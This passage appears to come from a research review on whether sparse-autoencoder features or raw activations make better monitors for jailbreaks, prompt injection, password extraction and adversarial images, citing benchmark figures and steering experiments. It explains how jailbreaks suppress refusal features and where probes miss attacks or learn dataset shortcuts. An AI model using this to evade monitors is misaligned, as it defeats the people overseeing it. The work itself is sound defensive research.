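The activation probe also benefited from features, because Smith and colleagues had used them to find and remove formatting differences between the two classes before training. They acknowledge that this slightly biases the comparison against feature probes, although they think they could have found the same problems in other ways.

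Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to the conclusion in an exchange about the results. Marks would not have expected sparse probes to generalise much better than ordinary ones even if a dictionary split activations perfectly into understandable concepts. On this view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, so a negative result is weak evidence about the quality of sparse autoencoders. The earlier three-concept example supports Marks, because a classifier with perfect features made the same mistake as the activation probe.

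One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small loss would have been acceptable, but that a large gap suggests the dictionary lacks the right concepts. The researcher added that this experiment was only one of several disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. I think the two positions are compatible in practice, because someone choosing a monitor needs to know which probe catches more attacks and can find that out without knowing whether the dictionary or the idea of a sparse classifier caused the gap.

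### Predicting refusal instead of harm

Another commenter in the same thread as Marks thought the task itself was unfair, because the model's notion of harm may differ from the labellers'. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ran a test much like that in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They first looked for features that cause refusal. For each layer, they took the ten features whose directions were closest to the "refusal direction", which is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. From these they kept the features with the largest estimated effect on whether the model starts to refuse. Seven features in Gemma 2 2B and ten in Llama-3.1-8B turned up for all seven kinds of harmful request they examined, and they treated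 these as the refusal features.

A classifier using only those few features outperformed a linear probe on raw activations. Both were trained on plainly worded harmful and harmless prompts, then tested on new plainly worded harmful prompts and disguised ones that had jailbroken the model. On Gemma, the feature classifier labeled 86% of the test prompts correctly and the activation probe 68%. On Llama, the figures were 75% and 51%.

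Yeo and colleagues counted a successful jailbreak as correctly classified when the probe labelled it *harmless*, because the model had treated it as harmless. For a safety monitor, that is a miss. Under a monitor's scoring, the activation probe flagged 97% of the successful jailbreaks on Llama and the feature probe flagged 34%. On Gemma, the activation probe flagged 48% and the feature probe 15%. The features tracked refusal better, but a monitor built on them would have missed most of the attacks.

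Even so, these numbers don't establish that the activation probe is a good monitor, because the test contained no harmless prompts. A probe that flagged everything would have looked just as good. On Llama, the activation probe also flagged 97% of the plain harmful prompts.

The experiment helps show which features a monitor should avoid. Yeo and colleagues compared successful jailbreaks with plainly worded versions of the same requests, which the models refused. In the jailbreaks, refusal features were 73% weaker on Gemma and 40% weaker on Llama. Features for the harmful content were 49% weaker on Gemma but only 10% weaker on Llama. On Llama, at least, jailbreaks seem to work mainly by weakening the refusal features while leaving the harm features mostly intact, so a monitor would do better to rely on the harm features.

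### A benchmark of four models

Rahman (2026), in *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, presents SAEGuardBench, which compares eight detection methods on six datasets. The activation probe had the higher AUROC on all four models:

| Model | Activation probe | Feature probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 | −0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.477 | −0.39 |
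| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 0.949 | −0.05 |

Unlike in DeepMind's test, features could have outperformed activations on three of the models here, but they still did worse. Rahman reports that the gap persisted at other layers, with wider dictionaries, with nonlinear classifiers and when the probes were applied to other datasets. A classifier given both the activations and the features reached between 88% and 106% of the activation probe's performance, depending on the model. The features therefore helped at the top of that range. At the bottom, the classifier did worse despite having all the activation probe's inputs, presumably because it overfitted to the added features. Rahman recommends detecting jailbreaks with raw activations, which reached 0.957 on held-out jailbreak datasets, and using features only to explain the flags.

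The size of the gaps is less convincing than their direction. DeepMind's feature probes were nearly perfect on familiar data using only a few features, while Rahman's scored about 0.71 on two other Gemma models. Smaller models, harder data, and dictionaries without chat fine-tuning could explain some of the difference.

The Llama-3.1-8B AUROC of 0.477 is slightly below chance, and reversing the monitor's ranking of the prompts would only raise it to 0.523. Random variation could explain a difference that small. If a monitor guesses on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, the standard deviation of its AUROC is about 0.04. With 1,000 of each, it is about 0.013. Either the features in this test gave the classifier almost no useful information, or they predicted harm on some of the data and the opposite on the rest.

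Features of Llama-3.1-8B can be useful. Yeo and colleagues got a usable refusal signal from a public dictionary for that model, and Fomin's feature probe flagged the ARIA prompt on it. The failure more likely came from the combination of this particular dictionary and probe.

A mismatch can arise when a dictionary is trained on a base model, before chat training. Yeo and colleagues' dictionaries were trained this way and transferred well enough for their study, but another dictionary might not. The text used to train a dictionary also seems to matter. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, found a Llama model much easier to interpret than Gemma 2. They credit the Llama dictionary, which was trained on chat data and offered more concepts related to conversation and jailbreaks. They call this an anecdotal impression,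 but it is consistent with DeepMind's gains from chat fine-tuning.

The choice of tokens can also make a monitor less effective. Chat models receive special markers around each message, and these may be absent from the ordinary text used to train a dictionary. Yeo and colleagues excluded the marker that opens the text because its activations are abnormally large. That marker comes before the prompt, so its activations are the same whatever the user writes. If a monitor that uses maximum pooling includes it, any feature that fires strongly there gets the same value for every prompt and cannot help tell them apart. The markers at the end of the prompt are less clearly a problem, because Yeo and colleagues found that refusal features were strongest there.

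Any of these faults could produce a score near 0.5, and such a score would be little evidence about features from a well-matched dictionary, so it seems safest to set the Llama-3.1-8B result aside. The activation probe still scores higher on the other three models, by 0.05 to 0.24.

### Steering with features

Features have done better at a related task, steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs to change what it writes. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (February 2026), Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues introduced a steering method called CC-Delta and compared it with steering in raw activation space.

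CC-Delta compares a harmful request on its own with the same request inside a jailbreak. It averages the feature values over the request's tokens in each version and subtracts one average from the other. The difference shows how the surrounding jailbreak changes the model's representation of the same text. Assogba and colleagues did this for 2,020 pairs of prompts from five jailbreak templates.

CC-Delta then discards features that change in more than 95% of the pairs, because such changes probably reflect the style of the templates. It uses a statistical test to select features that shift consistently in one direction, and ranks them by the size of their typical shift relative to its variation. While the model runs, CC-Delta pushes the top features back towards their values in the plain request, which the model is more likely to refuse.

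Assogba and colleagues mainly compared feature steering with contrastive activation addition, which computes the average difference in raw activations between the two kinds of prompt and adds it at the same layer. They scored each method on safety, meaning how little harmful help the model gave, and on utility, which combined a knowledge test, an instruction-following test and a fluency rating. On seven attacks left out of training, most of which reworded the request to make it persuasive, feature steering gave a better trade-off between safety and utility on all four models. On attacks included in training, contrastive activation addition did better on Gemma 2 9B.

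The team also used an automated attack in which a second language model rewrites the prompt over as many as twenty turns, guided by the target model's answers. The table gives safety scores from 0 to 1 under this attack, with each method at its best setting that kept the loss in utility within 0.25:

| Model | No steering | Raw steering | Feature steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
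| Gemma 2 9B | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.63 |

These differences are large and contrast with earlier work. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* found that feature steering made a model more robust to jailbreaks but worse at unrelated tasks. Assogba and colleagues think earlier attempts used too few features, since their own attempts often needed tens or hundreds.

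### Why steering doesn't settle the question about detection

A feature probe has to work with whatever the encoder gives it. CC-Delta avoids that restriction, because it adds the residual back after changing the features. Write s for the change to the feature values, which is zero for every feature outside the selected set. In the earlier notation, the steered activation is

W_dec (z + s) + b_dec + r = ĥ + r + W_dec s = h + W_dec s

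The method leaves the original activation h intact and adds the same vector, W_dec s, for every prompt. Assogba and colleagues point this out, and confirmed that adding the precomputed vector gives the same result without running the autoencoder. Both methods in the table therefore add a fixed vector to raw activations. Features helped to choose a better vector, and the dictionary's reconstruction error did no harm. Assogba and colleagues also tried 13 dictionaries for Gemma and found no consistent relationship between how well a dictionary reconstructs activations and how well it steers.

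Much of the benefit comes from the selection procedure. When the team dropped both token matching and statistical filtering on Llama, feature steering gave high safety but low utility. Matching tokens in raw activation space didn't work either, so the procedure seems to need features. However, the features it selects are not especially easy to interpret, and the 25 highest-ranked on Llama include one for health-conscious drinks and another for Java classes.

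The two tasks also differ in what counts as success. A steering method doesn't have to recognise an attack, because it can change the model's behaviour on every prompt. At its strongest setting, CC-Delta raised Llama's safety score to 99% while fluency fell to zero, so a model can score as safe by writing incoherent text in response to every prompt, without detecting any attack. Feature steering did better because it caused less unintended damage for a given gain in safety. A probe causes no such damage because it leaves the activations unchanged. Its equivalent drawback is false alarms, which depend on how well it separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

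A feature that is good for detection can be poor for steering, and vice versa. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguished features that track the input from features that shape the output, and found the first kind relatively ineffective for steering even when they looked relevant. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that the features most strongly associated with a behaviour are not the best ones for producing it. Conversely, refusal features control behaviour, since turning them down makes a model comply with harmful requests, but the probe that Yeo and colleagues built on them missed most successful jailbreaks.

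Raw steering is also a weaker baseline than an activation probe, so a method that beats raw steering may not beat a probe. Raw steering uses a plain difference of averages, which includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, including style and length. A trained probe can adjust its weights to discount the differences that don't help.

The study's only detector was OpenAI's moderation service, a text classifier. Filtering prompts with it raised safety under the automated attack to between 0.36 and 0.39. CC-Delta reached 0.25 to 0.36 when its utility loss was limited to 0.10, and scored well above the classifier only when it lost more utility. The comparison somewhat favors the classifier, because Assogba and colleagues didn't penalize it for harmless prompts it might block.

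A fairer way to apply the finding to detection would be to use CC-Delta's vector as the weights of a linear probe on raw activations. This probe would benefit from the feature selection and keep the residual. If it beat an ordinary activation probe on unfamiliar jailbreaks, features would have improved detection without the monitor having to compute them.

### Unfamiliar attacks on images

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) directly compares a feature detector with a raw-activation detector on another kind of attack, in which someone alters an image slightly so that a model misdescribes it. The tests used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that takes both images and text. The feature detector counts how many of 256 attack-related features are active and flags the image if the count exceeds a threshold set on clean images. The other detector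 compares the image's raw activations with the average for clean images and the average for attacked ones.

The researchers chose the features using an older attack and tested on two newer ones. At a single late layer, the detector using raw activations and the one using features both did badly. On one set of images, the raw detector caught 4% of one new attack and the feature detector caught 35%. Combining that layer with two earlier ones improved both detectors, and on average neither did noticeably worse on the new attacks than on attacks it had trained on. The earliest layer was the most dependable for features, probably because different attacks disturb fine textures and edges in similar ways. For unfamiliar attacks, the choice of layers mattered more than the choice between features and activations.

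Features had a clear advantage when the type of image changed instead of the attack. The study set up the detectors on medical images, with thresholds meant to give a 2% false-positive rate, and tested them on everyday images. The combined raw detector caught every image altered by one of the newer attacks but also flagged about 96% of clean images. The feature detector caught 99% of the altered images and flagged about 16% of clean ones. The study reports results only at those thresholds, so it's unclear whether the raw detector ranked the images badly or just needed a new threshold. It also didn't include a trained activation probe, which might have learned to ignore the difference between medical and everyday images.

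## Do features help when the whole data source is new?

A monitor can handle unfamiliar jailbreaks and still fail on prompts from a new source, where formats and labelling habits also change. Fomin compared activation probes with feature probes under this kind of shift, using about 105,000 prompts from his 18 public datasets. On average, the activation probe was more accurate on two Llama models and the feature probe was more accurate on a Gemma model, but a few datasets and the choice of threshold can change which probe does better.

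### Leaving one dataset out

The harmful prompts include direct requests for harm, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and instructions hidden in emails, code or tool results that the model has to process. The harmless ones include office emails and everyday requests. In a blog post on the project, *When benchmarks lie: evaluating malicious prompt classifiers*, "malicious" covers both harmful or inappropriate requests and attempts to manipulate an agent or extract secrets.

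The usual way to test a classifier on such a collection is to shuffle all the prompts, train on most of them and test on the rest, so every dataset supplies both training and test prompts. Fomin instead uses leave-one-dataset-out testing, in which he trains a classifier on all but one dataset and scores the prompts in the one left out. He repeats this with a new classifier for each dataset, so every prompt gets a score from a classifier trained only on the other datasets.

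Shuffling is especially misleading when a dataset contains only harmful or only harmless prompts, as 11 of Fomin's datasets do. For example, all 10,114 prompts in Mosscap are attempts to extract a password, and they share a system prompt telling the model to keep the password secret. If some of Mosscap is in the training data, a classifier can label the rest correctly just by recognising that system prompt.

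A monitor could do well in a shuffled test by recognising the source of each prompt, even if it could not detect harm. If it always identified the source correctly and scored each prompt by the share of harmful prompts in that source, Fomin's dataset sizes imply that it would label 90% of the prompts correctly and reach an AUROC of about 0.97, but it would have no basis for scoring prompts from a new source.

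The activation probes did lose a lot when the source was new. These are the pooled AUROCs:

| Model | Shuffled test | One dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Accuracy also fell on five datasets with a real mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, by 12.5 percentage points on average, so single-class datasets aren't the only cause. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on the jayavibhav dataset, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on SafeGuard. Some of the drop may come from differences in labelling, since different people built these datasets for different purposes, and one dataset lists political bias among its attack types. A monitor can't learn a labelling rule from data that don't follow it, whichever representation it uses.

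Fomin's test could be harder, because when it leaves out HarmBench, the similar AdvBench stays in the training data. Leaving out both lowered accuracy on them from 71.1% to 44.6%. About a tenth of the prompts, all harmless, have an exact copy in another dataset, so some held-out harmless prompts also appear in the training data.

### Features against raw activations

On Llama-3.1-8B, the activation probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.912 and the feature probe 0.838. Weighted by the number of prompts, their accuracies were 81.8% and 74.5%. Yet the feature probe was more accurate on 9 of the 17 held-out datasets (Fomin merges two of the 18). Its wins were mostly small and some of its losses were very large:

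| Held-out dataset | Prompts | Activation probe | Feature probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA (instructions hidden in emails, code and tables) | 15,000 | 63.1% | 26.1% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 10,114 | 79.4% | 65.2% |
| LLMail (instructions hidden in emails) | 9,998 | 71.4% | 58.4% |
| Yanismiraoui (multilingual jailbreaks) | 1,034 | 55.8% | 41.9% |
| jayavibhav (jailbreaks and ordinary prompts) | 10,000 | 69.1% | 76.6% |
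| Enron (office emails) | 10,000 | 82.6% | 85.7% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 520 | 90.8% | 92.9% |

BIPIA alone accounts for about 5.3 points of the 7.3-point gap between the two averages. Without BIPIA, Mosscap and LLMail, the feature probe would be ahead by nearly one point. But there is no good reason to ignore those three. Two of them test hidden instructions, which are a serious danger to an AI agent that reads other people's emails.

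All the accuracies are for a threshold of 0.5, although the activation probe's best threshold on BIPIA was 0.01. About 95% of BIPIA's prompts are harmful, so the feature probe's accuracy of 26.1% means it missed about three quarters of the attacks. A lower threshold might have caught many of them.

Pooled AUROC doesn't resolve this, because drift in scores between sources lowers it too. Fomin also trained a small neural network, which can learn nonlinear boundaries. It was about as accurate as the activation probe, at 80.1%, but had a pooled AUROC of 0.841, close to the feature probe's. So two monitors with similar accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 can differ by 0.07 in pooled AUROC. The network's results also give no sign that nonlinear boundaries help on a new source.

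Fomin's weighted accuracies for three models point in different directions:

| Model | Activation probe | Feature probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.8% | 74.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.0% | 81.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.3% | 76.2% |

On the 70B model, both probes read layer 50, and the activation probe's lead depends on how the datasets are weighted. If every dataset counts equally, the feature probe leads 80.1% to 77.4% because of InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 attacks hidden in tool results. The feature probe caught all of them and the activation probe caught 28.7%. Without InjecAgent, the activation probe leads again. That one result is hard to attribute to features in general, because on Llama-3.1-8B both probes caught nearly every InjecAgent attack, and on Qwen-3.5-2B the classifier caught none.

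### Why might Gemma be different?

The difference in layers doesn't explain why the feature probe did worse than the activation probe on Llama-3.1-8B. The features came from layer 27 and the raw activations from layer 31, but an activation probe at layer 27 was 82.3% accurate, slightly better than at layer 31.

The choice of token doesn't seem to explain it either. Both main probes read the marker that closes the user's message. Moving the feature probe to the last token of the formatted prompt raised its average AUROC within the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.904. But the same move raised the activation probe's accuracy on five of the six mixed datasets, so moving both probes wouldn't clearly favour features.

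The threshold is a more likely explanation. Gemma had the highest pooled AUROC of the four models (0.920, apparently for the activation probe), but its accuracy of 68.3% was far below Llama's 81.8%. A probe that ranks prompts slightly better but labels many more of them wrongly probably has its threshold in the wrong place. If so, the feature probe did better on Gemma at least partly because its scores happened to suit a threshold of 0.5. An AUROC for the Gemma feature probe would help settle this, especially if calculated within each dataset.

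The dictionaries differ as well. Fomin used Gemma Scope 2, which was trained partly on chat data, for Gemma, and a public dictionary for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B for Llama. The choice of dictionary could matter here, since a better-matched one closed about half of a gap in DeepMind's jailbreak experiment. But because the model and the dictionary changed together, the comparison can't separate their effects.

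Fomin's feature probe also differs from the kind the theory supports. It assigns a weight to each of 131,072 features, which is more weights than there are prompts in the whole collection. Even a feature that fires on only a handful of training prompts, perhaps all from one dataset, can get a weight. The k-sparse probes of Kantamneni and colleagues have far fewer weights because they select a few features first.

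Reading only one token may also hurt feature probes more than raw-activation probes. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) found that feature probes beat raw-activation probes when the feature probes used each feature's maximum over the prompt. Fomin's result therefore applies most directly to probes that use the full dictionary at one token. A probe that used selected features or maximum pooling could do better or worse on the same 17 datasets.

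### Can features reveal where a prompt came from?

Fomin trained a linear classifier to name which of 18 datasets a prompt came from, and it was more accurate with feature values than with raw activations. It was right 96.6% of the time with feature values, compared with 86.4% with raw activations at the same layer and 89.1% with raw activations at layer 31. Guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. If features represented concepts and left out incidental details, they should have made the source harder to recognise.

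Features add no information about the source beyond what the activations contain, but they make that information easier for a linear classifier to use, partly because the encoder is nonlinear and partly because the classifier has 32 times as many inputs. A harm classifier trained on features can use the same information, so converting activations into features does not by itself stop a monitor from learning to detect text that looks like Mosscap instead of detecting attacks.

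High accuracy on this test isn't a fault in itself, because password attacks and office emails differ in meaning and any good representation should distinguish them. The test is more informative when the sources resemble one another. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) used a linear classifier to identify which of three public collections ordinary chats came from, after removing markers specific to each dataset and replacing the assistant's replies with a placeholder. Using activations from Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier was still right 72.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Users' messages evidently contain traces of the dataset they came from.

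Even so, a harm probe may not use those traces. Fomin identified the 16 directions in activation space that best distinguish the datasets, and measured how much of the activation probe's weight vector lay along them. The share was 9.2%, far more than the roughly 0.4% expected by chance in a space of 4,096 dimensions, though most of the weight lay elsewhere. Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the drop on new datasets, and none of the repairs he tried eliminated it.

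### Probes trained on one source of each kind

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found much worse failures on new sources. They tested activation probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They trained each probe on at most 500 harmless prompts from Alpaca and at most 500 harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On new prompts from the same two datasets, accuracy was above 98%.

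The team then ran the probes on Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions, and on two collections of harmful requests. For the Llama models, the probes flagged these shares of each:

| Model | Harmful training data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
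| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

These numbers depend on the threshold because each test set contains only one class, but a badly placed threshold can't explain all of them. A probe that ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones would flag a larger share of the harmful ones at any threshold. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench prompts, and using the larger model didn't help.

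A likely reason is that the two training datasets differ in sentence form. Alpaca consists mostly of instructions, and ForbiddenQuestions mostly of questions. A probe could separate them by learning to label questions harmful and commands harmless. AdvBench's harmful requests are mostly commands, so that probe would label them harmless. The question-mark feature in DeepMind's early data was a similar shortcut, except that it associated questions with the harmless label.

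To check for such patterns, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in a prompt while keeping its grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original harmful prompts wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of innocent prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

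These controls are good evidence that sentence form strongly affected the probes. The rewording step is less decisive than it looks, because a language model also wrote Alpaca's instructions. The rewritten prompts might have passed only because they sounded like Alpaca. Rewording the harmful originals too would have shown whether the probes could still recognise harm when it was worded differently.

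A naive Bayes classifier, which adds up evidence from individual words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate on test prompts from the training sources, so wording alone is enough to separate those datasets. Activation probes may still use more than wording, since two classifiers can agree on familiar data for different reasons and then disagree on new data.

Fomin's results suggest that more varied training helps considerably. He trained an activation probe for Llama-3.1-8B on 16 datasets at a time and tested it on one that was held out. The probe flagged 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. The studies used different classifiers, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

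### Later tests of activation probes

*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, October 2026) reports another leave-one-dataset-out test, with 13 datasets, on Llama-3.1-8B, a larger Qwen-3.5 model and a model from the newer Gemma 4 family. It handles the single-class problem by ranking the harmful prompts from each held-out dataset against one shared pool of harmless prompts, so each harmful dataset gets its own AUROC. Ordinary activation probes averaged about 0.90 on Llama, 0.94 on Qwen and 0.92 on Gemma. On HarmBench alone, they scored 0.81, 0.89 and 0.85.

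So activation probes trained on many sources can rank unfamiliar attacks fairly well, but they do less well when few false alarms are allowed. When allowed to flag only 1% of harmless prompts, the Llama probe caught 31% of the harmful ones on average, and 24% of those in HarmBench. The shared pool's harmless prompts also mostly come from different sources than the attacks, so a probe can still score better by recognising the style of ordinary instructions.

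Wang and colleagues had noticed that when the models were asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, they labelled at least 96.5% of prompts correctly. The models therefore contained the information needed, but the probes hadn't learned to use it. David and Fomin tried to make this information easier to read by adding a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the last token of the instruction, and the system then discards the instruction before the model answers the user.

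This raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama and 3.2 on Gemma, but by only 0.6 on Qwen, which had less room to improve. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels A and B worked almost as well, with gains of 3.6 and 2.7 points on Llama and Gemma. The meaningful labels helped more at the strict threshold, where the Llama probe's average recall rose from 31% to 51%.

David and Fomin argue that the success of the A/B labels answers part of Wang and colleagues' criticism, because the instruction contains no attack vocabulary. This success shows that the improvement doesn't come from alarming words in the instruction. But the probe could still rely on alarming words in the user's prompt, and David and Fomin don't claim that it detects harmfulness itself.

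Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Latent Safety Probes*. They trained activation probes and a classifier based on word frequencies, fixed both, and applied them to prompts from an outside dataset. The activation probes had AUROCs between 0.873 and 0.886, while the word classifier had 0.607. If the probes relied only on the same vocabulary as the word classifier, they should have performed about as badly. They may still use other surface patterns, such as sentence form, which word frequencies capture poorly.

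Li and colleagues also found problems in their own earlier data. Some prompts carried item numbers that correlated with the label, and the same request could appear in both training and test sets. For the new experiments, they corrected the numbering and kept all versions of a request in the same set. Both problems would have raised the scores without making the probe better at recognising harm.

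Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, observed that in many public safety datasets the words alone are enough to predict the label. To address this wording problem, they built new datasets of minimal pairs, each made of two examples that are identical except for the part that decides the label. In one pair, the harmful request is about which home printer makes passable twenty pound notes, and the harmless one is about stage money. For jailbreaks, both examples in a pair use the same roleplay or other wrapper, so the wrapper doesn't indicate the label.

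With this control, probes needed far more data. On pairs of true and false statements, a probe on a model with half a billion parameters needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best AUROC, and a probe on a model with 72 billion parameters needed about 240. With a million labels, the AUROC was 0.82 for the smaller model and 0.944 for the larger. So activation probes can learn more than the usual differences in wording when the training data rule those out. Wu and Wei tested on pairs built the same way as the training pairs, so these scores don't measure performance on a new source. Minimal pairs from several independent sources would allow that test and make it much harder for activation probes or feature probes to succeed by recognising the dataset.

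## Do features carry over to new languages and encodings?

Translating a prompt changes its words but not what the user wants, so the right label stays the same. That makes a new language a cleaner test than a new data source, where labelling standards can change too. The claim that features generalise better rests largely on one such test. In October 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that a feature probe for bioweapons questions performed better than an activation probe on translated and encoded prompts. Later work on toxic text has found at most a small advantage for features, and activation probes sometimes perform almost as well on translated text as on the original.

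### Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

Bricken and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on synthetic prompts, using activations from the model's middle layer. They penalised large weights in both, and the feature probe's penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. They tested the probes on several other synthetic datasets and on one they call "human". One of the synthetic datasets was a copy of another, translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and into encodings such as base64.

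On the translated and encoded copy of the prompts, the feature probe had an AUROC of 0.96 and the activation probe 0.90. The gap was smaller on the original prompts, so features helped more when the form of the text changed. In one example, a biology student asks about the long-term complications of pneumonia in text-message spelling ("Wat r da long-term complicatns"). The activation probe classified the shorthand and ordinary English versions differently, while the feature probe labelled both harmless.

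The feature probe's performance depended on consistent formatting, the dictionary's training data, and maximum pooling. If a language model was trained with "Human" and "Assistant" tags around each turn, the text used for the dictionary and the classifier needs those tags too. The dictionary for this result was trained on a mix that was 90% biology text. Without maximum pooling, features did not beat raw activations on every synthetic dataset.

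Two of these choices give the feature probes an advantage. The extra biology text improved the dictionary, and the activation probe had no equivalent source of unlabelled data. Kantamneni and colleagues found that maximum pooling also favours features. Bricken and colleagues say attention pooling might improve both kinds of probe.

The same choices helped less on the human dataset. Extra biology text improved results on every dataset except that one, and reading only the last token worked better there than maximum pooling. In a larger experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, with a dictionary of a million features, maximum-pooled features did best on synthetic data, but raw activations did slightly better on the human dataset. The team suspects that maximum pooling lets the classifier overfit to synthetic text. Translation wouldn't expose that problem, because a translated synthetic prompt still contains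 the same requests in the same order. It could also preserve shortcuts like one the team found in its training data, where requests for academic formatting predicted that a prompt was harmless.

The AUROC of 0.96 covers all the languages and encodings together, so it doesn't show whether features helped with Korean, base64 or both. It also doesn't show whether any loss comes from worse ranking within a language or from scores that drift between languages.

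A sparse autoencoder's cutoffs could plausibly reduce how much a change of language shifts a probe's scores. Suppose the change moves the activations by 0.2 along each of ten directions, and a linear probe gives each direction a weight of 1. An innocent Korean prompt then scores 2 instead of 0, which is higher than a harmful English prompt that scores 1.5 because of one strong concept. If the ten directions are features with a cutoff of 0.5, the autoencoder sets the shifts of 0.2 to zero. The Korean prompt then scores 0 and the English prompt still scores 1.5, so the harmful prompt ranks higher.

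This protection has limits, because a new language also activates its own features. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found features that are active mainly in one language, and could identify a text's language by counting them. A harm classifier can put weight on such features, as Fomin's did with its feature for non-English or encoded text. This might strongly bias it towards flagging an innocent message in Korean.

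Bricken and colleagues ask readers to treat their findings like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. They call raw activations a strong baseline that may be preferable when accuracy matters more than interpretability.

### Toxic text in five languages

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on toxic text, using public dictionaries for Gemma 2. They trained classifiers in one language and tested them in another, using English, German, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each text, they summed each feature's values over all the tokens and recorded a 1 if the total exceeded 1 and a 0 otherwise. A logistic regression then classified the text from these binary values. They compared this method with an activation probe on the last token and a classifier based on word frequencies.

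Classifiers performed almost equally well on features and activations. At the middle of the three layers tested in Gemma 2 9B, the average F1 was 0.794 for features and 0.792 for activations. Across two versions of the model, three layers, and original and translated text, features scored higher in seven of twelve comparisons, activations scored higher in four, and one was a tie. No difference was larger than 0.014. These averages seem to include classifiers tested in a language they weren't trained on, since feature classifiers trained and tested in the same language scored at least 0.856.

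In another experiment, which varied the amount of training data, feature classifiers scored F1 between 0.85 and 0.90, against 0.80 to 0.85 for activation probes. But the pooling was also uneven in this experiment, because the feature classifiers used every token and the activation probes used only the last. Gallifant and colleagues also found that feature classifiers varied more across language pairs, and they call activation probes the more stable alternative.

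The feature classifiers lost a lot when they moved from English to other languages. These are the F1 scores for Gemma 2 9B, with the approximate number of features that appear in the top 20 for both English and the test language:

| Test language | Trained in English | Trained in the test language | Shared top features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.888 | 0.973 | 8 of 20 |
| Spanish | 0.768 | 0.926 | 7 of 20 |
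| German | 0.710 | 0.945 | 4 of 20 |
| Chinese | 0.592 | 0.856 | 2 of 20 |

The English classifier worked better in languages that shared more top features with English. With only four languages, this could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if shared features caused the transfer.

Language alone probably doesn't explain the losses. German is much closer to English than Russian is, yet the English classifier did far worse on German. Translating the texts into English should have helped considerably if the foreign words were the main obstacle, but it changed none of these scores by more than 0.003. The texts in each language may differ in subject or in what their annotators counted as toxic, in which case the scores partly measure how well the classifier handles a new data source.

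*Qwen-Scope* (2026) used the same collection of toxic text, but with more languages and a simple rule instead of a trained classifier. For each layer of two Qwen3 models, the study selected a few features that were active much more often in toxic English texts than in clean ones. It labelled a text toxic if any of those features was active at any token. In English, this rule reached an F1 above 0.90. The same features worked well in Russian and French, worse in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. The larger model's features transferred better.

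Those results are probably a little optimistic, because the study picked the best layer for each language using the test data. The study also didn't test an activation probe, so it can't show that features work better than one. Still, the results show that features chosen in English can detect toxicity in some other languages without any new labels.

### How much do activation probes lose?

An activation probe can perform almost as well on translated conversations as on the originals. Wiryadi (2026) translated the test conversations for McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probes into Indonesian and ran the probes without retraining them. The average AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.896 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 on Gemma 3 12B. The drop from synthetic training conversations to realistic ones was much larger, between 6% and 13%.

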